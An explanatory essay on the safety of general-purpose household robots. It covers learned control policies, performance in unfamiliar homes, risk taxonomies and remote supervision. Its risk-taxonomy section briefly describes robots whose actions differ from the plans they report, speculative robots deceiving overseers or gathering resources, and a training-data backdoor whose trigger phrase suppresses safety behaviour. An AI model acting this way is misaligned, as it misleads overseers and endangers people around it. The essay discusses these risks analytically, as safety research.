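# Safety and ethics of general-purpose robots in unknown environments

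## What learning-based robots can do in places they have never seen

A general-purpose robot is meant to carry out many different tasks on request, such as folding towels, clearing the table or fetching a parcel from the door. Several companies now build such robots, many of them humanoid, and want to sell them to households as well as factories. A stranger's home is an unknown environment, meaning one where the robot has never trained and whose layout, objects and people the designers did not describe. People disagree about whether companies must settle the safety and ethical questions before they release these robots. The answer depends partly on how the robots work and how well they perform now.

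### From the fenced arm to the learned policy

Most robots in use today are of an older kind. Five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported by Market Business News. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a typical one, an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An engineer specified the arm's path in advance, and the frame arrives in the same position every time. The arm does not need to detect people because a fence keeps them out of reach while it moves.

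A general-purpose robot runs a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses and what someone has asked it to do into movements. Rather than following movements written by engineers, a neural network learns them from examples, often recordings of people steering the robot through a task by remote control. *TAO-DA* (2026), a study of two-armed manipulation, collected 9,080 such recordings on one type of humanoid.

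Many current policies are vision-language-action models. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google DeepMind model to the G1 humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, sets out the cycle in detail:

1. Two cameras in the head, one regular and one wide-angle, each take an image. Other sensors measure the joints of the arms and hands, the tilt of the torso and the height of the body.
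2. The network combines these readings with the instruction and computes a "chunk" of movement for the next 1.6 seconds. The chunk contains target angles for the arms and hands. For the legs it contains only a walking velocity and a heading.
3. A separate controller, which learned by trial and error, converts those targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright.
4. When the chunk has run its course, the network takes in new images and computes the next one.

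In this set-up the network receives no new images while a chunk is running, so its latest image of the room can be more than a second and a half old. This matters for safety because a small child can cover a couple of metres in that time.

Other designs shorten the time between sensing and moving. In *Helix*, a model from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction while a fast one issues movement commands 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version in which the fast network also receives data from palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors, and controls every joint from the legs to the fingers. In all these designs a network generates the movements, so engineers cannot tell from the code what the arm will do when a cat jumps onto the table. They have to test it, or add another mechanism that limits what the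 network can do.

### Why a new home is harder than the demonstration room

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is used. It is the main technical reason a robot can perform well on video and badly in someone's kitchen, and even a small difference can be enough to cause trouble.

In *EATR-Stereo* (2026), a humanoid robot attempted a task with a bottle that stood either where the training demonstrations had placed it or somewhere new. Nothing else differed between the two conditions. When the bottle was somewhere new, the share of task stages the robot completed fell from 75% to 40% with GR00T, a widely used model, and from 80% to 50% with another model. Each model had only twenty trials, so the exact percentages mean little, but all four comparison models did worse with the bottle in a new position.

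Tests in simulation can be larger, and they show the same pattern. *Z-sight* (2026) reports results on a simulated benchmark that scores models in both clean and randomised scenes. One recent model, Xiaomi Robotics-0, succeeded in about 63% of clean trials and 18% of randomised ones.

Homes vary in far more ways than these experiments do. Beds differ in height, towels in size and thickness, and rooms in lighting and flooring, and owners move the furniture. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, argues that this is why most commercial robots stay in factories and warehouses. It says a method that generalises weakly can still do very well where the objects and their locations never change. The company adds that even impressive demonstrations usually rely on data from the test scene or a very similar one.

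In *TAO-DA*, three models had average success rates of between 80% and 88% on single-arm tasks, but the researchers had fine-tuned every one of them (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) with recordings from the same robot and the same tasks. A buyer can infer little from such a rate about how well a robot would work in her own flat. Rivière and Denain sensibly propose that nobody should assume a robot's skills transfer to new places and objects unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

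### Finishing the task and avoiding harm

Public discussion of robots often confuses reliability with safety. Reliability is about whether the robot finishes the task, while safety is about whether it avoids harm, even when it fails. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a hot pan, a staircase or the robot's own weight. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

Reliability and safety are separate properties. A robot that leaves a towel half folded is unreliable but has hurt nobody. A robot can also complete its task and make the house more dangerous, for example by clearing the table as instructed but leaving the carving knife on a shelf within a toddler's reach.

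Reliability alone does not make a robot safe. A robot that does twenty chores a day and succeeds at 99% of them, a far higher rate than any result so far from unfamiliar homes, would still fail about 73 times a year. Dropped socks would only be a nuisance, but two or three dropped kettles would be a serious problem, and the success rate does not distinguish between them. Higher reliability usually helps because it reduces the number of failures, but it does not remove hazards such as a knife on a low shelf.

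Nearly all the figures that follow measure reliability.

### What the trials found

The most informative test so far comes from Figure. On 17 September 2026 it reported trials of a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. The model had first learned from Index, a dataset of videos of people doing ordinary tasks at home and at work. Contributors film themselves and upload the videos through an app, and Figure's *Introducing Index* reports a total of more than 16 million. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a write-up on the Korean PyTorch forum, reproduces the counts from Figure's charts. The time limits in the table below also appear in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026).

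| Task | What counted as success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, at most one minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in a basket, at most three minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth, at most one minute per pillow and per side | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
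| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

(Figure's own text gives 9% for the last figure; the counts work out at 8.3%.)

These are company figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. But the study design is better than most in the field. Figure gave no partial credit, kept the model fixed from house to house, and used toys, towels and bedding that did not appear in the data for those tasks. The two versions of the model had the same architecture, task data and evaluation, and differed only in whether they had first learned from Index. Infobae reports that the evaluations were blind. The jump from about 8% to 56% is therefore fair evidence that recordings of human behaviour help a robot cope with places it has never seen.

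Figure's trials are weaker evidence of a general-purpose robot. The company calls them "zero-shot", which means the robot performed without training on the case at hand, but only the homes and the objects were new to it. Figure had already trained the robot on each of the three chores with data from other places, and used a separate version of the model for each chore. The trials did not test any other chores.

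According to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as the earlier Helix 02 and achieved the same success rate in 30 unknown homes that Helix 02 had reached at a single site where it had trained. This is progress, but the comparison is between a new model and an old one, so it does not show that unfamiliar homes are now as easy as familiar ones. To measure the remaining effect of distribution shift, Figure would have to test Helix 2.5 in both settings.

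Park explains that Figure stopped a trial and counted it as a failure if a person had to step in for safety reasons. This rule is strict and reasonable, but it groups safety stops with failures such as a crumpled duvet. Of the 420 trials, 183 (44%) failed, and the success rate does not show how many of those were safety stops. A family deciding whether to let the robot in would want that number first. The sample is also limited because each chore averaged fewer than five trials per home, and all the homes were in one region.

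Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that controls an entire humanoid, whereas its predecessors moved only the upper body for table-top work. A second model plans the steps of longer jobs and checks progress. When told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf, the humanoid Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin.

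DeepMind's own success rates vary widely by task. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* cites press reports of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* adds 68.4% for one task in which the robot picks something up using its whole body. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's reading of the same charts, reports that a simple two-fingered gripper did much better than a human-like hand at fine work, with 89.6% on precise insertion. These percentages measure dexterity, not how well the robots perform in unfamiliar homes. A robot that handles light bulbs well may still fail with rubbish bags more often than it succeeds, so its owner cannot judge how well it will do one task by watching it do another.

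Physical Intelligence had robots working in unfamiliar homes before Figure did. Its 2025 paper *π0.5* claimed the first demonstration of a fully learned system that could clean a kitchen or bedroom in new homes. Rivière and Denain, who reviewed the evidence in February 2026, report that the model learned from about 104 homes and performed almost as well as a version trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. They also report that the company's later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. For laundry in general, the company reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

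On this evidence, Rivière and Denain placed laundry folding and bedroom tidying in a category they call "validated in lab", one step short of pilot use. They put cooking in the earliest research stage, because robots have shown only fragments of the task and none has learned new recipes from a handful of examples. They add that cooking is hard because kitchens vary enormously and the worst failures can be dangerous. The chores robots do best are mostly those in which a mistake does the least damage, so their success rates with towels and toys are no reason to trust them with a stove.

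Most robots are also three to ten times slower than a person. The paper does not present this as the main obstacle, since a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. But a slow robot saves no time if someone has to watch it.

Many announcements don't include success rates. In August 2026, Figure's chief executive released a video of a robot climbing a short ladder and described the climb as fully autonomous. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) noted that the company had not published how often the robot succeeded. A video of one successful climb doesn't show whether the robot succeeds 95% of the time or 5%.

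### In factories and in homes

Where robots reach high reliability, people have usually simplified the task or the place. DYNA Robotics had a robot fold only napkins for 24 hours, and the company reports that it folded more than 850 with a 99.4% success rate. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put reliability in warehouse picking above 99%. Amazon's Vulcan arm, a leading example, works in a zone without people.

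In the best-known factory trial of a humanoid, BMW used Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, for ten months in 2025 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Market Business News reports that, according to BMW, the robot positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over about 1,250 operating hours, or roughly 72 parts an hour. BMW also installed additional safety barriers and partitions. The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can keep up one repetitive job for a long time, but BMW did not test how the robot would behave among people in a place that nobody had prepared for it.

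The millions of robots already in private homes are vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, each built for one job, and general-purpose machines are only beginning to arrive. The clearest case is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. In autumn 2026, its order page offered early access for $20,000 or a subscription at $499 a month, with US deliveries due to start that year. According to the company's launch announcement, subscription deliveries would follow later, and deliveries to other markets would begin in 2027. 1X describes NEO's autonomy on arrival as basic, and owners can book a remote operator for harder chores. Figure had not opened sales to households when it published its trials, according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*, although its chief executive had spoken of a lease at about $600 a month. DeepMind had released the part of Gemini Robotics 2 that controls movement only to early-access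 partners.

These are mostly statements of intent, and they do not establish how many robots are in homes by December 2026. They suggest that the general-purpose robots in private homes at the end of the year are early-access and trial machines with limited autonomy, and that their makers still rely on human help for chores the robots cannot do alone.

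## The case for settling safety before general skills arrive

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that safety has to shape a general-purpose robot from the first dataset onwards, because by the time the robot is capable, its developers have already fixed much of what it can sense, predict and refuse. They call it a common misconception that safety can wait until these robots, which still fail at simple chores, become competent.

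The idea predates today's robots. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford-led report on large AI models trained for broad use, urged researchers to address safety before developing such models for robots, while they could still choose which data to collect. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also warns against treating safety as an afterthought to capability.

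### Three classes of risk

Sinha and colleagues sort the dangers by source. They call the first class contextual hazards, where safety depends on the situation as well as on the robot's movements. Some of these are physical, such as a collision or a dropped load. Engineers handle them by precisely defining a set of unsafe states, such as positions too close to a person, and designing the controller to keep the robot out of that set. The approach has worked on drones and autonomous vehicles.

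Other contextual hazards concern semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean. A robot should not give a one-year-old a whole blueberry, which could choke the child, or drape a blanket over a space heater. A blanket can have much the same shape on a heater as on a stool, so a rule about distances and forces does not separate the two cases. The harm may come an hour later, when the heater switches on and the robot is in another room. Sinha and colleagues think it is infeasible to write out every semantic safety rule.

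Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against people's values even though the user meant no harm. A robot may plan badly, for example by deciding to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance, or it may carry out a good plan badly, for example by crushing a bag of crisps while picking it up. Sometimes its movements do not match the plan it reports, which leaves a supervisor with little basis for predicting the next failure. Misalignment also includes robots frightening people without touching them and, much further from today's machines, robots gathering resources or deceiving their overseers because this helps them complete a task.

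Adversarial actors are people who misuse a robot or attack it. A general-purpose robot follows free-form instructions, so a malicious user can ask it to use any skill it gains. Attackers can also target its software. Sinha and colleagues describe a backdoor in which a harmless-looking phrase, planted in the training data, suppresses safety behaviour whenever it appears in an instruction. Robot makers often build on language models whose training data they cannot inspect, so they would struggle to find such a backdoor. Misuse can also violate privacy. In 2020 a Roomba vacuum cleaner recorded a woman on the toilet, and screenshots ended up on Facebook.

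The classes need different remedies. A force limit softens a collision but doesn't solve the blueberry problem, and a robot that handles blueberries correctly may still obey a burglar. The evidence for the classes is also very different. Engineers have studied collisions for decades, whereas the examples of deception and collusion come from other AI systems, mainly language models.

### Failing the task without dropping the protection

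Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, concentrate on physical harm in the home. Their goal is open-world safety, which means that a robot should keep to its safety requirements in situations it has never met, including when it cannot do what someone has asked. For example, if a robot is already carrying a hot drink and cannot deliver it, the robot should put the drink down away from people, not just refuse the job.

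Their main example is a request to move a desk lamp. The robot may have handled lamps and glassware before, but this time the lamp's cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. A conventional collision check compares the arm's planned path with the pitcher's position and finds enough clearance. When the robot lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher off the table, even though the arm never touches it.

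To prevent this, the robot has to detect that the cord links the two objects and predict what lifting one will do to the other. If the camera angle hides the cord, Tsai and colleagues want the robot to look from another side or ask the user. If it still cannot tell, it should postpone the move or make only movements that would be safe even if the cord were caught. Leaving the lamp in place means failing the task, but it avoids breaking the pitcher.

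They set two conditions that must hold throughout the interaction. *Protection validity* means that the limits the robot applies still express the safety requirement in the present situation. "Keep the arm ten centimetres from the pitcher" is a sensible limit on an ordinary table, but once the cord is round the handle, the robot can obey that limit and still break the pitcher.

*Protection viability* means that a safe response is still available. Suppose the robot detects the cord only after lifting the lamp. If the cord is slack, the robot can lower the lamp again. If the pitcher is already tipping, it is too late, and an abrupt stop may leave the cord under tension. Because its sensing is slow, a humanoid like the one in *CLIFT* may lose its chance to respond before its network receives another image.

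Validity depends on what happened earlier as well as on what the cameras show. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not paint remains, and a log entry of "cleaned" does not prove that the paint came out. The robot should therefore check the cloth or use one it knows to be clean.

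The proposal makes two large assumptions: that the robot's ordinary software cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely. In a cluttered kitchen, it is often unclear whether the robot has enough information. Tsai and colleagues also report no new experiments. Their examples help clarify what a safe household robot would have to do, but they are not evidence that anyone can build one.

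A sufficiently capable robot might detect the cord without separate work on safety. Tsai and colleagues accept that better perception and memory would help, but they answer that a robot will still reach the limit of its task skills somewhere and needs a safe way to fail when it does. This is a good answer, although a more capable robot would reach its limit less often.

*open questions in physical ai safety*, a forum post, rejects another hope, that safety will carry over from chatbots. It describes this as treating the robot as a language model plus an actuator, and argues that acting in the physical world raises problems of its own. Penn Today reports a similar view from George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, who sees substantial progress in aligning chatbots but not robots.

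### Why the order matters

None of this yet shows that safety work must come early. For that, the position needs an argument about timing, which runs roughly as follows:

1. As a robot gains skills, it can enter more kinds of hazardous situation.
2. Nobody can undo some of the physical harm it may do there.
3. The design choices that would prevent such harm are easier to make early than to reverse later.
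4. Developers should therefore build in safety while they are building the skills.

The history of robotics supports the claim about skills. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey, traces how the idea of safety has widened. Engineers analysed hazards and added redundancy for industrial arms, then limited force and pressure for collaborative robots, which work beside people. For robots that run large AI models, the survey adds value alignment, monitoring during use, and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

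Combinations of objects make the problem grow quickly. Bleach and ammonia are far more dangerous mixed than apart, and the lamp threatened the pitcher only because of the cord. A robot that can move 20 kinds of object can bring together 190 pairs, while one that can move 200 kinds can bring together 19,900. Most pairs are harmless, but the robot or its designers must identify the dangerous ones.

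Skill also prevents some accidents, and neither Sinha and colleagues nor Tsai and colleagues measure which effect is larger. But even if skill reduces harm overall, a new task can bring hazards that the old protections do not cover, so developers have to extend a robot's protections whenever they give it new tasks.

Safety should be settled early because some injuries cannot be undone. A company can patch a robot's model overnight, but the patch won't help someone the robot has already scalded. Tsai and colleagues add that the physical world has no reset, so a robot that abandons a job halfway may still be holding a pan. Much household damage can be put right, though, by refolding a towel or buying another pitcher. Irreversibility therefore justifies a strict standard for burns, falls, poisoning and fire, and a much looser one for crumpled bedding. It is also a reason against learning by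 trial and error wherever a single error could maim someone. Private recordings deserve similar care because their owner may never get every copy back.

Some early choices are harder to reverse than others. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers mostly collect recordings of experts succeeding. A model trained on few failures has little basis for predicting one, and recording more failures may mean putting people and robots in dangerous situations. Architecture also affects safety, since a robot with no memory of loosening a jar's lid may later pick the jar up by the lid. Further training can make a model safer, but it may also erode the general skills that made the model useful.

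Hardware sets the firmest limit because a software update cannot add a missing sensor. A robot with no sense of smell, for example, cannot detect that milk has gone off before serving it.

For software, the claim that safety cannot come later is too strong. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) presents a safety module that developers can add as the last stage of an existing robot model. In the paper's tests, the module kept several kinds of model within their safety limits with little effect on task performance. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) even argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that safety mechanisms should be separate from the model, so that engineers can verify and update them independently.

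But an added mechanism needs suitable limits and information. The 2025 module relies on experts to specify the limits, which its designers admit is demanding work. A limit on the arm's path would not have saved the pitcher, and a filter cannot respond to heat that no sensor measures. A company can send a new filter to ten thousand robots far more easily than it can fit them with temperature sensors.

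### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, is a classic account of the problem of late correction. He argued that people can easily steer a technology while it is young but do not yet know enough about the harm it will do, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so many other things depend on cars that change is difficult.

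Household robots could become entrenched in the same way. Once a company has built its factories around one robot body and families have arranged their care around the robot, adding a missing sensor means a recall. Competition can make the entrenchment worse. Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge thought rivals tend to optimise the prevailing design instead of exploring alternatives.

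All this favours acting early, but the dilemma also makes early action difficult. If nobody can foresee the harms of a young technology, developers who try to settle safety early cannot know everything they need to prevent. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that early technologies are still changing and that their effects become evident only as people deploy them and scale them up. A fault that injures someone once in every 10,000 days of operation would take about 27 years, on average, to appear in one home, but would appear about once a day in a fleet of 10,000 robots.

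Collingridge himself advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. He also recommended keeping options open and choosing technology whose performance suffers little from error. For robots, this would favour safety mechanisms that engineers can update separately, spare sensing capacity, and soft materials that make a control failure less harmful. These choices help even when nobody knows which fault will appear, but they cannot undo the first serious injury, so foresight is still necessary.

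Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that without some ability to predict harm nobody can say how much to spend on it. He addresses this by treating foresight as a matter of degree. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, was much easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908.

### Would early safety work solve the wrong problems?

A sceptic could object that, because foresight is difficult, safety work on machines that do not yet exist will solve the wrong problems. Robot designs change quickly, and a safeguard that fits this year's models may be useless for later ones. Sinha and colleagues seem open to this objection because they deliberately discuss "notional systems" instead of particular technologies.

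One reply, also based on that choice, is that many of the hazards come from the home, which is already familiar and will contain kettles, stairs, infants and bleach whichever kind of network moves the arm. A requirement such as "do not pull the pitcher off the table" does not depend on how the robot works. Tsai and colleagues likewise say that their position does not depend on the architecture they sketch. For any design, they would ask what outcome the robot was to protect, what current evidence supports its reading of the scene, whether a safe response remains, and what happened when it acted. On Croy's scale of foresight, the physical hazards of a household robot are closer to those of the electric car in 1990 than to those of the car in 1908.

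The reply is weaker for the more speculative risks in the taxonomy. People have long experience with scalds but none with household robots that collude, so a detailed safeguard designed now could easily address the wrong problem. Early effort is better spent on requirements that will outlast any one design and on things that are hard to add later, such as sensors and records of failures. Methods tied to a particular kind of model can wait until developers have settled on that model.

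The argument is stronger for starting safety work early than for keeping every robot out of homes until that work is complete. Sinha and colleagues want developers to build safety in from the beginning and keep working on it throughout deployment, and they concede that no training will cover every situation a robot may meet. Anyone who wants to forbid release until the safety work is complete must also show that developers can find the remaining hazards without data from real homes. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt that they can.

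## The case for early deployment under human supervision

Companies that want robots in homes early share Collingridge's doubt that people can foresee a new technology's effects. They argue that if nobody can list a household robot's hazards in advance, developers will have to discover many of them in real households, and that it is better to do this while there are few robots and a person can step in.

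### Why developers want robots in real homes

Homes vary too much for a laboratory to reproduce. A company can build a dozen mock kitchens, but it will fill them with objects and clutter that its staff thought of. Developers of language models could draw on the web, which held an enormous range of text. Pebblebed, an investor in a San Francisco cleaning company, points out in its profile of the company, *Tau Robotics*, that nothing similar exists for robots doing housework. Existing robot datasets often cover a single environment or a few tasks. Companies now spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, according to an industry estimate in PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

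Developers make the same argument about hazards. A test engineer might never think of looping a lamp cord round a pitcher, but something like it will happen in one of ten thousand homes. If a person is watching, she can stop the robot, and the company can then correct every robot it has sold. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X making a similar claim, that data from real tasks improves NEO's safety as well as its abilities.

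Delaying deployment also has risks. Cornelia Weinzierl, a cofounder of Tau Robotics, told MIT Technology Review that cleaning has high turnover and a high risk of injury (report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). If she is right, people will keep getting hurt doing this work until capable robots are available.

Early release can also keep expectations modest. In EQT's *Meet NEO, the Robot Ushering In The Age of The Home Robot*, Ted Persson, whose firm invested in 1X, says 1X preferred a robot that learns on the job to one that owners would assume could do anything. He also says Tesla and Waymo survived in self-driving because they collected data from the first day. However, companies that dropped out had collected plenty of data too.

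The argument that robots need early deployment to gain skill is weaker than it looks, because Figure's large improvement in unfamiliar homes came from the Index videos, which the company gathered without putting a robot in anyone's house. The argument that deployment is needed to learn about hazards is stronger, because a video of a person folding towels doesn't show how a 30-kilogram robot falls over. But even this only shows that robots have to be tested in somebody's home. That could be an employee's home, which is where 1X has started.

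### How 1X runs NEO

1X protects people first through the design of the robot's body. According to its product page, *NEO*, the robot weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and has a soft polymer lattice around its hardware. Its motors pull on tendons, which 1X says makes the movements gentle, and covers over the joints keep fingers from getting caught. 1X also lists a head injury criterion of less than 250. This is a crash-test measure of how dangerous a blow to the head is, but the number is hard to interpret because the page does not state which part of the robot strikes the head, or how fast.

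A soft body makes a bump less harmful, but it does little to reduce the danger from what the robot is carrying. NEO can carry 55 pounds (25 kg), so 1X also limits its tasks. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise in the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, that NEO will open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights by itself from the first day. 1X blocks cooking entirely at first, according to SmartMania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Chief executive Bernt Børnich also rules out picking up very heavy, hot or sharp objects, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

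When NEO does not know a chore, 1X relies on remote operation, in which a person elsewhere controls the robot. SmartMania describes how a session works. The owner books a time with an "Expert", a 1X employee in the United States, who can connect only when the owner grants access at that time by voice command or phone. Rings of light at the robot's ears then change colour to show that a person is in control. The Expert wears a virtual-reality headset, looks through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head and guides the robot through the chore. 1X promises to blur any people in the picture and to keep the robot out of rooms the owner marks as off limits. The owner can end the session at any time, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

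Afterwards, 1X uses the session to train the model that NEO runs on, so the robot should need less help with similar chores. Owners can opt out of sharing data, but Børnich told reporters that the company cannot improve the product without that data, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Some of these measures have side effects. If an owner closes the bathroom to the robot, the robot cannot clean it. Blurring protects people's privacy, but it may make it harder for the Expert to tell that a child is reaching for the cup in the robot's hand.

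A larger gap in supervision is that NEO may operate with nobody watching. It works autonomously by default, and 1X advertises that owners can schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home. The Expert supervises only booked sessions. Outside them, the claim that a human supervisor makes early use tolerable does not apply, and safety depends on the soft body, the short list of permitted tasks and whatever protections run on the robot.

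Børnich has admitted that remote operators will do most of the work at first. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that none of the tasks in an early Wall Street Journal test was autonomous. SmartMania describes an early press trial in which NEO, with a person steering it, took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. If 1X's plan succeeds, though, human control will shrink as the robot takes on more kinds of tasks, which will bring more kinds of hazards.

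### What 1X has delivered

1X's own pages show that it has built robots and begun testing them in employees' homes, but not that any paying customer has received one by December 2026.

1X's most detailed account is *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April. The company had taken 10,000 pre-orders in the first five days, and customers were asking where their robots were. Børnich answered that some would get a NEO in 2026 and others later. For now, the company was giving priority to its internal team to speed up development and testing in homes. A 1X press release (2026) from the same day also describes customer shipments as still only planned.

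The factory could build up to 10,000 robots a year, but actual output was probably far smaller at that point. 1X reported making 17,000 motors there. NEO has 75 separately moving axes, 44 of them in the hands. If each axis needs one motor, 17,000 would be enough for about 230 complete robots, or about 550 without counting the hands. This rough estimate suggests that in spring 2026 the evidence from homes came from hundreds of robots at most, mainly in the homes of 1X employees. Employees know the robot's weaknesses and are likely to forgive them, so their experience is a poor guide to how other families will get on with it.

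### Tau's cleaners and Figure's trials

Tau Robotics already works in customers' homes, selling visits instead of robots. It uses a version of the Unitree G1 with Tau's own cameras and claws. Tau generally drops off two robots with a supervisor, according to Menow's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients*. A trained operator steers remotely while software helps with balance and the motors, according to Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco*. The person supervising can let the software do a task alone, then take back control.

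Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, has said that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid by itself, according to Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*. Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that the robot can already vacuum and mop without help. For making beds and folding laundry, a pilot performs the motions and the robot copies them.

The magazine's reporter booked a visit without at first disclosing that they were a journalist. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote controller's equipment. A second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

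These two visits are only anecdotes, but they support part of the developers' argument. A company can learn a lot in a few afternoons about ordinary things like stairs, hot weather and taps. But Tau has done too few cleanings to learn much about rare hazards, such as accidents that happen once in several thousand visits. Weinzierl said the company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, while TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* gives a lower count of nearly 100, with about 160 hours of work.

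In Figure's home trials, the robots worked autonomously, and a safety stop ended the trial. This is a sensible way to collect early evidence because no customer is waiting for the work, and the person who stops the robot doesn't need it to finish a chore. The evidence would be far more useful if Figure published what caused each safety stop.

Tau's supervision is closer than what 1X plans for most of NEO's working day. Tau also requires an adult to be at home, according to PYMNTS, and anyone present can ask for the session to stop. But every hour of cleaning takes up an hour of somebody's time.

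### How quickly can a remote operator intervene?

A remote operator cannot immediately stop a robot when a child runs in front of it. The camera image has to cross the network, the operator has to notice the danger and react, and the command has to travel back. Suppose this takes half a second in total, a figure not measured on either company's system. An operator who first has to work out what is happening will need longer.

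The distance the robot covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the delay:

1 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.5 m

A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre in the half second before it begins to brake. At NEO's listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, it travels 70 centimetres. If a child is coming towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the gap closes by another half metre in that time. Braking from 1 metre per second to a stop at a steady 2 metres per second squared takes a further 25 centimetres, and a humanoid that brakes too hard may fall over.

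Arms are a bigger problem. 1X lists a hand speed of 8 metres per second. Even at a quarter of that speed, a hand would travel a metre in half a second, farther than most household movements require. By the time the operator's command arrives, the hand may already have hit someone or knocked a glass to the floor.

A remote operator can prevent harm that develops slowly and in view of the cameras, such as when a robot is heading for the stairs or about to leave a wet cloth on a socket. Protection against fast movements has to run on the robot itself.

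The operator also knows less than a person in the room. Road to VR points out that ordinary virtual-reality equipment does not let its user feel whether a surface is soft or fragile. Tau keeps the robot's microphones off, according to The Gadgeteer (2026), so an operator can speak to the household but cannot hear a reply. This protects privacy, but the operator will not hear a smoke alarm or someone shouting "stop". Companies should give residents a physical stop button that works without the operator.

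The connection can also fail, as it did in effect when heat shut down Tau's equipment. A robot needs a fallback, a simpler behaviour it switches to when it can no longer rely on its usual control. Standing still is a reasonable fallback on a flat floor, but the robot needs something better on a staircase or when it is holding a full bucket.

### One person watching many robots

Tau charged $30 for an hour with one robot when a reporter booked, and later $60 for a weekly visit with two. PYMNTS reports that each robot has its own operator. At these prices, a company that pays an operator for every robot has a strong reason to have one person supervise several. Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, a market analysis, expects operators at 1X to move from doing the work to handling only unusual cases.

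Having one person supervise several robots could be safe if most of the robots rarely needed help and could wait for it. But two may need help at once. Suppose one person supervises ten robots, and each needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one robot starts to need help, the chance that at least one of the other nine already does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. With twenty robots, the chance is about 62%.

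It is optimistic to assume that robots will run into trouble independently, since a faulty software update or a network failure could affect all of them at once. People also find it hard to stay alert for something that seldom happens, so supervisors can become less attentive as robots improve. A supervisor who switches to a robot in a new house also has to understand the room before she can help, which takes far longer than half a second.

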